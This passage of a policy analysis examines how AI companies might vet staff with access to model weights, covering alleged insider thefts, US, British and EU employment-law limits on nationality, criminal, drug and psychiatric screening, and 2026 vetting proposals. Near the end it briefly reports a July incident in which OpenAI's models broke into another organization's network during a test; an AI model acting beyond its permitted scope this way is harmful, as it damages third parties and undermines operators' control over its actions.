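The state-sponsor bar would apparently have worked in only one case, which involved phone processors. In February 2026 federal prosecutors in San Jose charged three engineers of Iranian origin, a married couple and the wife's sister, with stealing chip secrets from Google and other companies and moving some of them to Iran. News reports described the wife as a US citizen, her husband as a green-card holder and her sister as a student-visa holder. If those were their statuses at the time of the alleged thefts, the pathogen list would have barred only the sister. The couple, who prosecutors say worked with her, would have kept their access.

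The case most like classic espionage involves Twitter. Prosecutors said two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, looked up private information about critics of the Saudi government and passed it to Saudi officials. Abouammo is a US citizen and Alzabarah a Saudi national, according to SouthGATV's *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia*. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022. One of the charges was that he gave the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Alzabarah left the country before prosecutors could charge him.

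The discretionary bar might have helped in this case. Western intelligence officials warned Twitter in late 2015 that the Saudis were grooming an employee, The New York Times reported in 2018. An official with the power that HHS has over laboratories could have cut off Alzabarah's access based on that suspicion. But by then he had already looked up the data of thousands of users.

| Person | Barred category before the act | Suspected agent of a foreign power? | What exposed them |
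|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding (Google) | None | No known suspicion, and most of his ties were to private firms | Google learned of his uploads, then of his pitch to investors |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan (OpenAI), alleged | None | No known suspicion | Staff found the recorder, and OpenAI traced it to him |
| Xuechen Li (xAI), alleged | None known | No, he left for an American company | Security logs, according to xAI |
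| Tang Tan and another former Apple employee, alleged | None known | No, they left for an American company | Apple's investigation and documents from the lawsuit |
| Three engineers (Google and others), alleged | State-sponsor bar, for one of the three | No known suspicion before the files moved | Google's security systems flagged one of them |
| Ahmad Abouammo (Twitter) | None, as a US citizen | Possible, but no known warning about him at the time | The FBI's investigation |
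| Ali Alzabarah (Twitter), alleged | None | Yes, but only late | A warning from Western intelligence, reportedly |

### What a wider bar would have caught

Nobody ran the FBI's check on these people, so the table can't show what the check would have found. But their histories show no sign of a conviction, a warrant or a commitment to a mental institution. Bruce Ivins's record had none of these.

Wider bars would have covered more of the people in these cases, but they would also exclude more people who work at AI labs. A bar on all Chinese citizens, including those with green cards, would have covered Ding but not Alfozan. At the example lab of 1,000, it would exclude 304 people, 114 of whom have green cards. A bar on all non-citizens, such as the one for classified information, would have covered Ding, Alfozan, Alzabarah and two of the three engineers in the Iranian case, but not Abouammo.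 It would exclude 504 people at the example lab. It would also have stopped covering Alfozan if he had become a citizen, and his citizenship interview was less than six weeks after OpenAI found the recorder.

Most of the serious cases have a link to the person's country of origin, which supporters of a nationality bar could cite. Ding went to Chinese companies, and prosecutors allege that the Iranian engineers sent files to Iran. But presumably only a tiny share of the thousands of engineers from these countries in Silicon Valley steal anything. The cases can't show how much higher that share is than among other staff, partly because federal investigators have looked harder for theft connected with China and Iran than for theft by Americans who change jobs.

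Employers' monitoring exposed more of these people than any government agency did. That favours watching what staff do over checking who they are, but monitoring can catch people too late. Ding started uploading files 19 months before anyone at Google confronted him, and if they had been model weights, he could have delivered them long before then.

### Who is missing from the table

Ten people are too few to estimate any rate from, and one more case could change the pattern. The table also includes only people who were caught. Ding used his employer's own cloud service and boasted about Google's technology to investors, which a careful thief would avoid. The person a screen most needs to stop, such as an engineer recruited by a foreign service who copied one file, told nobody and stayed in her job for another five years, wouldn't be in the table.

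An employer that discovers a theft may also keep quiet about it to avoid alarming customers and investors, or because it can't prove who did it. Companies sue when they have a defendant and something to recover. Prosecutors can hold a case back to protect an intelligence source. The table therefore probably overrepresents clumsy thieves relative to spies.

The most important gap in these cases is that none of the ten people is publicly accused of taking the weights of a leading AI model. Unlike documents, the files for a large model can run to hundreds of gigabytes or more, so copying them out through a notes app is impractical, and a company can set an alarm on any transfer of that size. But a thief who gets the weights out has a finished model, whereas someone with Ding's files still has to build a supercomputer and train one.

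### What is known about theft of weights

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent letters to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the renamed xAI) dated 30 September 2026, the day OpenAI found the recorder. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights illegally, and asked what the companies do to prevent it. He warned that one such theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of weight theft are known and that the companies did not immediately comment. The letters may produce little, because a member of the minority party cannot normally force a company to answer.

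The best-known losses of weights involved people outside the companies that had trained the models. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta was sharing only with approved researchers, on a public message board. In January 2024 a version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's employee. A screen that covered only a company's own staff would have missed both leaks. The pathogen law avoids this gap because it applies to anyone who possesses the material, whoever employs them. Neither leak is known to have involved a foreign government, and both models were much weaker than today's best.

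China's AI companies can also copy American models without an insider, by training their own models on an American model's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing this. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The report has a classified annex, so its public findings may leave out what the committees know about other kinds of theft.

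If Chinese companies can get most of what they want through distillation, a bar on staff from China protects less than its supporters hope, because customers do the distilling. But a copy trained on a model's answers is usually weaker than the original, while stolen weights would give a thief the exact model, including any abilities the company hides from the public. If American companies get better at blocking distillation, a foreign government will also have more reason to look for an engineer who can copy the weights.

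## What an AI company may refuse without a statute

In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 over the way it checked whether new staff could see export-controlled technology. The Justice Department had found reasonable cause to believe that the company engaged in "unfair documentary practices" against people who were not US citizens, according to JURIST's *DOJ reaches $365,000 settlement with General Motors in discrimination dispute* (2023).

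The Justice Department faulted GM for requiring green-card holders, until at least September 2021, to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. It also faulted GM for merging its export check with Form I-9 from at least July 2019 until May 2021. Every US employer uses that form to record that a new hire may work in the country. Federal law lets new hires choose which of the accepted documents to show for it, but GM demanded particular ones from non-citizens.

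GM did not need the passports, because it had misunderstood the export rules, which let green-card holders see controlled technology without a licence. In the department's view, GM had also broken section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 1986 to stop employers from discriminating by citizenship or national origin. Besides paying the penalty, GM had to separate the two checks, train its staff and accept monitoring.

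A pathogen laboratory can turn away an Iranian scientist on a visa because Congress has ordered it to. An AI company that copied the pathogen list on its own initiative would have no such order, so it would have to justify each category under ordinary employment law, and several would fail.

### SpaceX and the change in enforcement since 2025

A company that copied the pathogen list's nationality bar would turn away some refugees, whom section 1324b expressly protects. In August 2023 the Justice Department accused the rocket company SpaceX of turning away all refugees and asylees (people granted asylum). It alleged that from September 2018 to May 2022 SpaceX discouraged them from applying and refused to consider or hire them for jobs ranging from rocket engineer to barista and dishwasher.

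Musk argued that federal restrictions on sharing national security technology left SpaceX no choice, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Seeks to Drop SpaceX Anti-Immigrant Hiring Accusations*. The export rules don't support him, because they treat refugees and asylees like citizens and green-card holders. But nobody ruled on whether SpaceX had discriminated. SpaceX sued, arguing that the Justice Department's in-house judges were unconstitutional, and a federal court in Texas halted the department's case in November 2023, as JURIST's *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX* (2023) reported. In February 2025, a month into President Trump's second term, the department asked to drop the complaint. An in-house judge dismissed it "with prejudice", so the department can't bring it again, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for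 discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* (2025).

The department still enforces section 1324b, but now mostly on behalf of Americans who lose jobs to visa holders. Harmeet Dhillon, the head of its Civil Rights Division, called this a top priority in a July 2025 statement (Justice Department, 2025). By October 2026 the department had reached 15 settlements in a year over citizenship discrimination, according to *DOJ and DOL Intensify Enforcement Against Tech Employers* (2026), a client alert from Morrison Foerster, a law firm that represents employers in such cases.

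OpenAI, one of those employers, and its subsidiary Statsig settled in August 2026 for $3.2 million, of which $1.2 million was a penalty and $2 million was for a back-pay fund. Before a company can sponsor a worker for most kinds of employment-based green card, it has to advertise the job and show that no qualified US worker is available. The Justice Department said that OpenAI kept such jobs off its public careers page, required applications by post and advertised on late-night radio, according to Engadget's *DOJ extracts $3.2 million from OpenAI over hiring discrimination allegations*. The companies denied the allegations, HR Dive reported.

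An AI company that kept visa holders away from its weights would be unlikely to attract this administration's attention. But a worker can file a charge within 180 days of the discrimination, and if the department doesn't take up a claim of deliberate discrimination within 120 days, the worker can bring it before the in-house judges. A later administration could also resume cases like the one against SpaceX, and the company's access rules may still be in force then.

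The government has made it harder for some staff to leave the unprotected group. Gulf News' *US green card freeze* reports that on 8 October 2026 the Labor Department stopped processing labour certifications for eight companies, including Microsoft. Most employer-sponsored green cards require this certification. If Microsoft adopted a rule that exempted green-card holders, an engineer there who had just begun the green-card process could wait indefinitely for the exemption.

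### Whom the citizenship rule protects

Section 1324b forbids two kinds of discrimination. The ban on national-origin discrimination protects anyone with permission to work. The ban on citizenship discrimination protects only four main groups, according to the text in the U.S. Code (2020):

- US citizens and nationals;
- green-card holders, unless they put off applying for citizenship;
- refugees;
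- people granted asylum.

Staff on temporary visas such as the H-1B are not in any of these groups. At the example lab of 1,000 people, a rule against all foreign persons would exclude 315, none of whom could complain of citizenship discrimination under this statute. If the lab required US citizenship, it would also exclude 189 green-card holders, and most of them probably could bring such a complaint.

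Green-card holders lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, usually after five years. A Chinese engineer, for instance, may hold a green card for decades because she would lose her Chinese nationality by becoming a US citizen. A company could then refuse her for not being a US citizen without breaking the citizenship rule, but it couldn't refuse a colleague who got his green card last year for the same reason.

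Section 1324b covers hiring, firing, and recruitment or referral for a fee, but it doesn't mention an employee's duties once hired. A company might not violate it by moving a green-card holder from work on the weights to other research at the same pay, though refusing to hire her because the job involved weights almost certainly would. Judges can order an employer to lift restrictions on an employee's assignments, which leaves some room to argue that the statute covers assignments too.

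Congress also wrote several exceptions. Employers with three or fewer employees are exempt. A company may prefer a US citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen, but this applies to a choice between two people and doesn't justify a general rule. The most important exception allows citizenship discrimination that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. The Attorney General can also approve a restriction that an employer needs in order to do business with a government agency.

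Export rules rarely meet that test. The Justice Department's fact sheet for employers, *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), states that these rules contain no hiring requirements. They may require a licence, but they don't require the company to reject anyone who needs one. So even during the June 2026 order, Anthropic could not have cited it as a reason to refuse a refugee or a green-card holder. A contract for classified work is different, because the government generally requires cleared staff and clearances go almost entirely to citizens. The exception then covers only the jobs under that contract.

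An AI company checking who needs a licence could also follow the fact sheet's advice to check only people whose jobs involve controlled items, tell them why it is asking, and store their papers separately from the I-9 forms. The fact sheet advises against advertising that export rules require US citizenship.

A recent ruling may make such advertisements less risky. In August 2026 one of the Justice Department's in-house judges held that a discriminatory advertisement isn't a violation by itself, though it can be evidence in a hiring case, and the Attorney General let the decision stand, according to INDIA New England News' *US Justice Department Lets Ruling Stand on H-1B-Only Job Advertisements* (2026), which relays a Breitbart report. The case concerned a job board for visa holders, but the same reasoning would apply to an advertisement for "US citizens only".

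The statute sets a penalty of $250 to $2,000 per person for a first violation, and inflation adjustments have since more than doubled those amounts. Back pay can cost far more. If a company wrongly refuses an engineer a $500,000 job and she takes one that pays $350,000, each year of back pay would cost the company $150,000.

### When a citizenship rule becomes a national-origin rule

Employers with 15 or more staff must also comply with Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Unlike section 1324b, it applies to the terms of a job as well as to hiring and firing. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* that an employee who challenges a transfer as discriminatory needs to show only "some harm", not serious harm. An engineer who lost access to the weights, and with it the most important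 part of her work, could probably show that.

Title VII does not mention citizenship. Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen who lived lawfully in San Antonio with her American husband, applied for a job as a seamstress at the Farah Manufacturing Company, which hired only US citizens. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973) the Supreme Court ruled against her by eight votes to one. The majority reasoned that national origin means the country a person or their ancestors came from. Farah could hardly have been hostile to people of Mexican origin, since they made up more than 96 percent of its San Antonio workforce.

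Under *Espinoza*, an employer can generally require US citizenship without violating Title VII. Congress partly closed that gap with section 1324b, which would protect a new green-card holder in Espinoza's position today but does not protect visa holders from such a requirement.

But the Court said a citizenship rule is unlawful if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. Its example was an employer who hired non-citizens of Anglo-Saxon background but not those of Mexican or Spanish ancestry. A company that let Canadian visa holders handle its weights and refused Chinese ones would be doing something similar. It could answer that it accepts Chinese Americans, so it is judging citizenship rather than ancestry. That defence might succeed, but the company would have to make it in court.

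The law therefore pushes companies towards the broader rule. A bar on all foreign persons is easier to defend under Title VII than a bar on a few nationalities because it treats every foreign country alike. At the example lab, though, it would exclude 105 more people than the pathogen list's bar would with China and Russia added, and few of those 105 come from a country that anyone is worried about.

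Title VII's national security exception lets an employer refuse or dismiss someone who doesn't meet a security requirement, but only if the requirement belongs to a security programme under a federal statute or a presidential executive order. The pathogen law fits the exception. A programme that a company devised itself doesn't qualify, and neither does a voluntary promise to the government. A company could also argue that nationality is a genuine qualification for the job, but courts accept that defence only in narrow circumstances.

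Visa holders can use two other laws. Section 1981 of title 42, a civil rights law from just after the Civil War, gives everyone in the country the same right to make contracts as white citizens have. The federal appeals court that covers California has read it to forbid discrimination against non-citizens, and held in 2024, in a case against Meta, that it also protects US citizens. Courts have not settled whether a company breaks this law by accepting green-card holders and refusing people on visas. A California regulation also forbids discrimination over immigration status unless federal immigration law requires it. It was probably meant to protect undocumented workers, but its wording is broad enough to cover an engineer on an H-1B visa.

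These laws also apply to measures short of barring someone. If a company asked only its Chinese-born engineers about relatives, property and travel abroad, it would be treating them worse because of national origin. If it asked everyone with weight access about outside income and foreign business interests, it would face much less legal risk, and it would also learn about an American working for a foreign company. Likewise, a company should ask for a police certificate from anyone who has lived abroad for, say, more than a year, whatever passport they hold.

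### Psychiatric history and drug use

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 limits a company's use of category (F), which covers mental health rulings and commitments. The act protects people with a record of a disabling condition, including those who have recovered. An employer can't ask about psychiatric history before making a job offer. It may ask afterwards if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job, but it can withdraw the offer only for a reason that is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

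A company that refused someone access to model weights because she was committed to a mental institution 25 years ago would almost certainly lose a lawsuit under the Americans with Disabilities Act, since it could not show that the commitment makes her more likely to copy a file. The Act lets an employer exclude someone who poses a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk to health or safety, judged for the individual. Model theft would be hard to fit into that definition.

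The Act doesn't stop a company from responding to an employee's conduct. The company can suspend an engineer who threatens colleagues, as Bruce Ivins did in 2008, even if an illness explains the threat. California's disability law covers milder conditions than the federal Act does and applies to employers with as few as five staff.

The Act does not protect current illegal drug use, so a company may refuse someone because she takes cocaine or a friend's Adderall. It does protect people who have completed treatment and stopped using drugs.

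Since January 2024, California has forbidden most employers to penalize people for using cannabis off duty and away from the workplace, or for failing a test that detects only the inactive traces it leaves in the body for weeks. Employers also can't ask applicants about past use, but they can still discipline someone who is high at work. The law exempts jobs that need a federal background investigation or security clearance, and it gives way to federal testing requirements, including those in contracts. Unless one of these exceptions applied, a California lab that copied category (D) would have to leave out cannabis, the drug its staff are most likely to use.

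California also limits drug testing. Its constitutional right to privacy applies to private employers, and its courts have been more willing to let employers test applicants than current staff. A lab could test every new hire for other drugs, but it would have more trouble justifying random tests of researchers whose work poses no physical danger.

### Criminal records in California

California's Fair Chance Act, in force since 2018, doesn't let most employers ask about convictions until they have made a conditional job offer. If a company then wants to withdraw the offer, it must go through these steps:

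1. It assesses the individual case, weighing how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves.
2. It tells the applicant in writing which conviction is the problem, and gives her a copy of any report it relied on.
3. It waits at least five business days for her reply, in which she can dispute the record or describe how she has changed.
4. If it still refuses her, it tells her so in writing and explains her right to complain to the state.

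A company that applied category (B) automatically would skip the first step and make the third pointless. It would also have trouble finding older convictions, because California generally bars background-check firms from reporting convictions more than seven years old. San Francisco employers face a similar seven-year limit on the convictions they may consider.

State regulations extend the Act to existing staff whose records an employer reviews because of a policy change. A lab that began screening everyone with weight access would therefore have to follow these steps even for people who had worked there for years. It could still refuse someone with a recent conviction for stealing trade secrets, such as Linwei Ding, because the connection with the job is obvious.

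A company may not consider an arrest that didn't lead to a conviction. It may ask about an arrest if the person is awaiting trial, but it isn't clear how far it can act on the answer. Suspending the person's access to model weights until the trial ends would be easier to defend than withdrawing the job.

An exception applies where another law requires the employer to check criminal records or to restrict a job because of them. This exception allows a pathogen laboratory at a California university to obey the federal list. No equivalent law covers an AI company's weights.

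### Staff in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, so a London office that refused Iranian or Chinese citizens would be discriminating directly, which employers can't justify with a business reason. A private company could try to use the Act's exception for proportionate steps to safeguard national security. Another exception covers discrimination required by British legislation, but not by an American statute, so a US company could face an American order to exclude a British-based engineer and a British tribunal that considered the exclusion unlawful. The EU's race equality directive doesn't cover nationality discrimination, but employers still can't discriminate between citizens of EU countries, and some member states go further. French labour law, for instance, protects people from discrimination over the nation they belong to.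 In both Britain and the EU, data protection law generally bars private employers from processing criminal records unless domestic or EU law authorizes it, so an office in Paris or Dublin couldn't simply run the American checks.

### The nine categories at a California lab

A California lab could apply any of the nine categories if a federal statute authorized it, because Congress can override the employment laws that would otherwise prevent this. A government contract, which has less legal force, can justify a citizenship requirement or a drug test, but a contract clause alone would probably not excuse a breach of disability law.

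| Category | Could the lab apply it as written? | What the lab could do on its own |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Under indictment | Probably only with a statute | Ask about charges awaiting trial and suspend access case by case |
| (B) Conviction | Only with a statute | Refuse after an individual assessment, if the offence bears on the job |
| (C) Fugitive | Probably alone | Withhold access until the person resolves the warrant |
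| (D) Unlawful drug use | Alone, except for cannabis, which needs a federal requirement or contract | Refuse current users of other illegal drugs, and act on intoxication at work |
| (E) Unlawfully in the US | Alone for people without permission to work, whom it can't lawfully employ anyway | Little more, since refusing people with valid work permits is risky |
| (F) Mental health ruling or commitment | Only with a statute | Act on threats or other conduct |
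| (G)(i) National of a state sponsor of terrorism | Only with a statute, or an executive order or contract that imposes the bar under a federal security programme | Ask all staff with access the same questions about foreign ties |
| (G)(ii) Acts for such a country's government | Alone, with evidence about the individual | Ban undisclosed work for any outside organization |
| (H) Dishonorable discharge | Probably only with a statute | Assess the court-martial conviction like any other |
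| (I) Belongs to or acts for a terrorist organization | Alone, with evidence about the individual | Refuse or dismiss, without inferring membership from religion or origin |

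## Proposals of 2026 for vetting AI staff

Congress could pass a law letting AI companies apply the pathogen list to their staff, but no member appears to have proposed one in 2026. The main proposals would leave the decision about each employee to the AI company, and several would make the checks stricter for people with more access.

In June, President Trump offered companies the government's help with vetting, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In July, Khawam and Schnabel argued on Just Security for published vetting rules instead of sudden bans on foreign staff. In September, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet people, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

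| | Who decides | Which facts count | Effect of nationality | Who is covered | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen list | HHS, after an FBI check | Nine categories, plus reasonable suspicion | Bars some nationals of three countries | Everyone with access to select agents | To HHS, then a court |
| NSPM-11 | Presumably the company, with agencies' help | Not specified | Not specified | Staff of willing companies | None |
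| Khawam and Schnabel | The company, sometimes on the government's advice | Foreign contacts, conduct, finances | No general bar, but some people need an export licence | All staff, in three levels | None proposed |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | The company | Whatever its own policy counts | No bar reported | Staff of large Pentagon AI suppliers | None reported |
| Companies' present practice | The company | Mostly unpublished | Employment law limits its use | Varies by company | Unpublished |

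### The offer of government help

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, a week before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. He gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, staging mock attacks, securing data centres, and "assisting with personnel vetting".

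The memorandum has only those four words on vetting. It doesn't specify which employees the agencies would check, what they would look for, or what a company should do about a bad result. Its closing clause states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. An engineer who lost access to model weights on an agency's advice might never find out why, whereas a scientist who fails the pathogen check learns of the refusal and can contest it.

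The 120 days ended on 3 October, and no agency or company appears to have announced a vetting partnership. One may still exist, since intelligence agencies rarely publicize such work.

The case for government help is that companies can't search the FBI's classified files or learn what US intelligence agencies have heard about recruitment attempts. At Twitter, for example, the warning about one employee came from Western intelligence officials.

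The strongest objection is that the government could use this help to reward or punish companies. In the same memorandum, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with his policies, one of which is that no supplier should be able to switch off or restrict AI the military relies on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as largely a response to the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* interprets the memorandum as an invitation to every AI company except Anthropic, although the NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic, whose foreign staff the government has questioned most, may therefore be the least likely company to get help vetting them.

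In practice, a company would find an agency's advice hard to ignore, though defenders of the offer can reply that it is free to do so or to refuse the help altogether. If it kept an engineer on against the advice and she then stole the weights, its managers would have to justify that decision. The advice could therefore work much like a bar on employment, but without published categories.

A voluntary partnership also might not protect the company in court, because it probably falls outside Title VII's national security exception. A company that removed an engineer because an agency was worried about her nationality would probably still have to defend the decision.

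### Stricter checks for people with more access

Khawam and Schnabel start from the technology control plan, a written procedure that many defence contractors, chip makers and universities already have for deciding who may see export-controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department's guidance on these plans includes personnel screening, along with physical security, information security, training, self-evaluation and commitment from management.

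They would adapt the plans for AI in two ways. An ordinary company logs who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file, so an AI company should log prompts and answers instead. It should also vet its staff at three levels:

- For most staff, it would check immigration status and search for their names on government lists.
- For people who query unreleased models, or who test models for help with weapons or hacking, it would also review foreign contacts, much as the arms-export rule does.
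- For the few who could move the raw weights or disable a model's safeguards, it would add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

At the third level, the company would borrow from SEAD-4, the guidelines that officials use to decide on security clearances. Khawam and Schnabel mention foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Like the pathogen list, the guidelines also include criminal conduct, drugs and psychological conditions, but under SEAD-4 officials weigh each problem against facts in the person's favour. For instance, an official could decide that 25 years of good conduct outweigh an old conviction for drunk driving.

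The clearance guidelines treat serious debt as a warning sign, but none of the nine pathogen categories covers it. An engineer who owes $300,000 to a gambling website may have more reason to sell a file than a colleague who smokes marijuana.

Nationality would still matter in some jobs. Export rules let a company release certain controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, so the company would need a separate licence for each of them. The rules for arms technology are stricter, because the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. A lab also can't always tell beforehand whether a model's answer will count as arms data, so Khawam and Schnabel expect that labs may have to keep some staff out of tests designed to draw out weapons information. A Chinese engineer on a work visa could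 be excluded from those tests even after passing every level of vetting.

Their evidence mostly concerns what the United States would lose by excluding foreigners. They cite an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of their other figures look wrong. They report, citing MacroPolo, that the share of researchers at leading conferences with first degrees from China rose from 29 to 38 percent in five years, but the 29 percent covers all authors and the 38 percent only those working in the United States. They also say that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers are at US institutions, whereas Carnegie found that 69 percent of those in its 2025 sample worked in China. Their point that American labs depend on foreign researchers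 still holds despite these mistakes.

Companies have used control plans for decades, which shows that the plans are workable. This is weaker evidence that the plans stop thieves, because a spy who passes the screening leaves no trace in a company's compliance record.

The main objection is that a review of foreign contacts can become a nationality bar, as the arms-export test would at the example lab if read literally. A cautious manager could refuse most of the staff from China without mentioning nationality. The reply is that a reviewer can ask what a contact involves and distinguish a mother from a business partner, which a fixed list can't do. Khawam and Schnabel also want the agencies to publish the framework, which would give managers some common standard. But they describe no appeal, so an engineer whose manager misapplied the standard would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

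Under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that uses an outside firm for certain background investigations must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the person ask to see the findings. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

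Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedural requirements for defined sensitive jobs. Either change would make a mistake harder to find. Applicants to the pathogen programme could win appeals because they knew what the FBI had found. The government could at least give the person a summary of the information, as a judge may order under the pathogen law.

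The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has already written something similar for scientific research. Its *Risk Determination and Mitigation NSPM-33* lists questions for reviewing researchers, covering conflicts of interest, foreign talent programmes, foreign obligations such as venture capital, and the sensitivity of the person's access. The chart ranks a current harmful affiliation as more serious than a past one and lists failure to disclose as a separate risk.

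That would suit AI companies better than the pathogen list in one respect, because it separates what a person is doing now from what he did years ago. But the questions also cover foreign education, which at an AI company would draw attention to everyone who earned a bachelor's degree in Beijing, including people who have since become US citizens.

### Bills that require reports or guidance

The Banks–Gillibrand bill, introduced on 29 September, would apply to companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts for AI and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that did. These companies would have to describe their policies on vetting, access controls and theft of model weights when they bid for a contract, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report espionage,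 theft and similar incidents, within 72 hours if the incidents posed an acute risk to national security.

The bill would let each company choose its own disqualifiers. Banks argued that adversaries are working to steal the technology and "exploit any weak link", and that the Pentagon needs to see enough to stop insider threats. He and Gillibrand don't appear to have offered evidence that any particular kind of vetting works.

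A company with poor vetting could comply with the bill by describing that vetting accurately. But the Pentagon would get the description along with the bid, so it could prefer a supplier with better controls or make improvements a condition of the contract. An official who reads reports from several companies could also compare their methods, which nobody outside the companies can do now. The bill would not cover companies that stay away from large military contracts, however good their models are.

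Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), shows how Congress could describe the people it worries about without naming countries. The incidents it defines include attempts by a foreign adversary, or someone acting for one, to get sensitive information through "compromised personnel" or "covert affiliations". This resembles category (G)(ii) of the pathogen list but isn't limited to state sponsors of terrorism. If an engineer took a secret salary from a foreign intelligence service in return for confidential files, that would count as an incident at the company whatever her nationality.

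Representative Ronny Jackson offered a milder measure in the House in June, as an amendment to the defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would have the Defense Secretary issue non-binding guidance for AI contractors. The guidance would identify the jobs and systems that need extra security and recommend a framework based on the sensitivity of a person's access.

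Jackson's timetable oddly gives the Secretary 180 days to issue the guidance but a year to assess the risks it addresses. The Secretary would then update the guidance. Voluntary advice is a reasonable way to start when the evidence is thin, but the companies that most need it can ignore it.

SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook* describes an older bill with a similar approach, sponsored by Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young. The bill would have the NSA write a security playbook for AI that covers theft of weights and insider threats. A summary on the legislation website Congress.wiki, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, warns that the vetting the NSA recommends could particularly burden smaller organizations.

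Bills that haven't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and will set the agenda in the new Congress. That probably helps Gillibrand's proposals more than Jackson's.

### Calls for tighter limits

The clearest demand for a nationality bar is the senators' letter about the Energy Department's laboratories, which Senator James Lankford's office published in *Lankford, Cotton, and Colleagues Urge Department of Energy to Ban Chinese Nationals*. One of the senators' concerns is that Chinese nationals with access could compromise the Genesis Mission, an AI programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 and that relies on the laboratories.

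Under their proposal, the Energy Secretary would make a single decision for everyone, and nationality alone would be enough to exclude someone. The proposal does not cover private AI companies, but it could affect them. In NSPM-11, Trump told the Energy Department to develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, including in partnership with the private sector. If the Secretary agreed to the ban, a company that sent staff to work at a laboratory might have to leave its Chinese engineers off the team.

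The senators cite intimidation in answer to people who prefer individual vetting. Even continuous vetting would help only if an engineer reported a threat against her parents or began to act strangely. But the senators' numbers count the Chinese nationals who have access and don't measure misuse.

Other proposals concern models rather than staff. In May more than 60 of Trump's allies signed a letter organized by Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against technology that replaces people. According to Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, the letter calls for mandatory testing and government approval of AI models (Axios, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). Such a power could still affect employees, because an official who can refuse approval for a model can also ask who works on it. The Commerce Department's order in June showed how easily a control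 on a model becomes a control on foreign staff.

Five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand, objected to that order in a letter on 3 August, noting that it covered foreign employees inside the United States (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). They accepted that the government can't be passive, and cited a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another organization's network during a test. But according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they wanted Congress to write public rules, because customers who fear suddenly losing access may switch to Chinese models.

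A public law could protect staff as well, although the senators proposed no criteria for vetting them. The administration has preferred to work privately, so publishing rules for vetting staff would be a change for it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had not released its framework for advanced models by mid-October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

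### What companies say they do now

The fullest account comes from Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report of 24 November:

- OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and has had a former FBI agent, Aristedes Mahairas, as its head of corporate security since August 2025. It uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices.
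- Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. It told the newspaper that it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk.
- Meta keeps its superintelligence laboratory in a building that other staff can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

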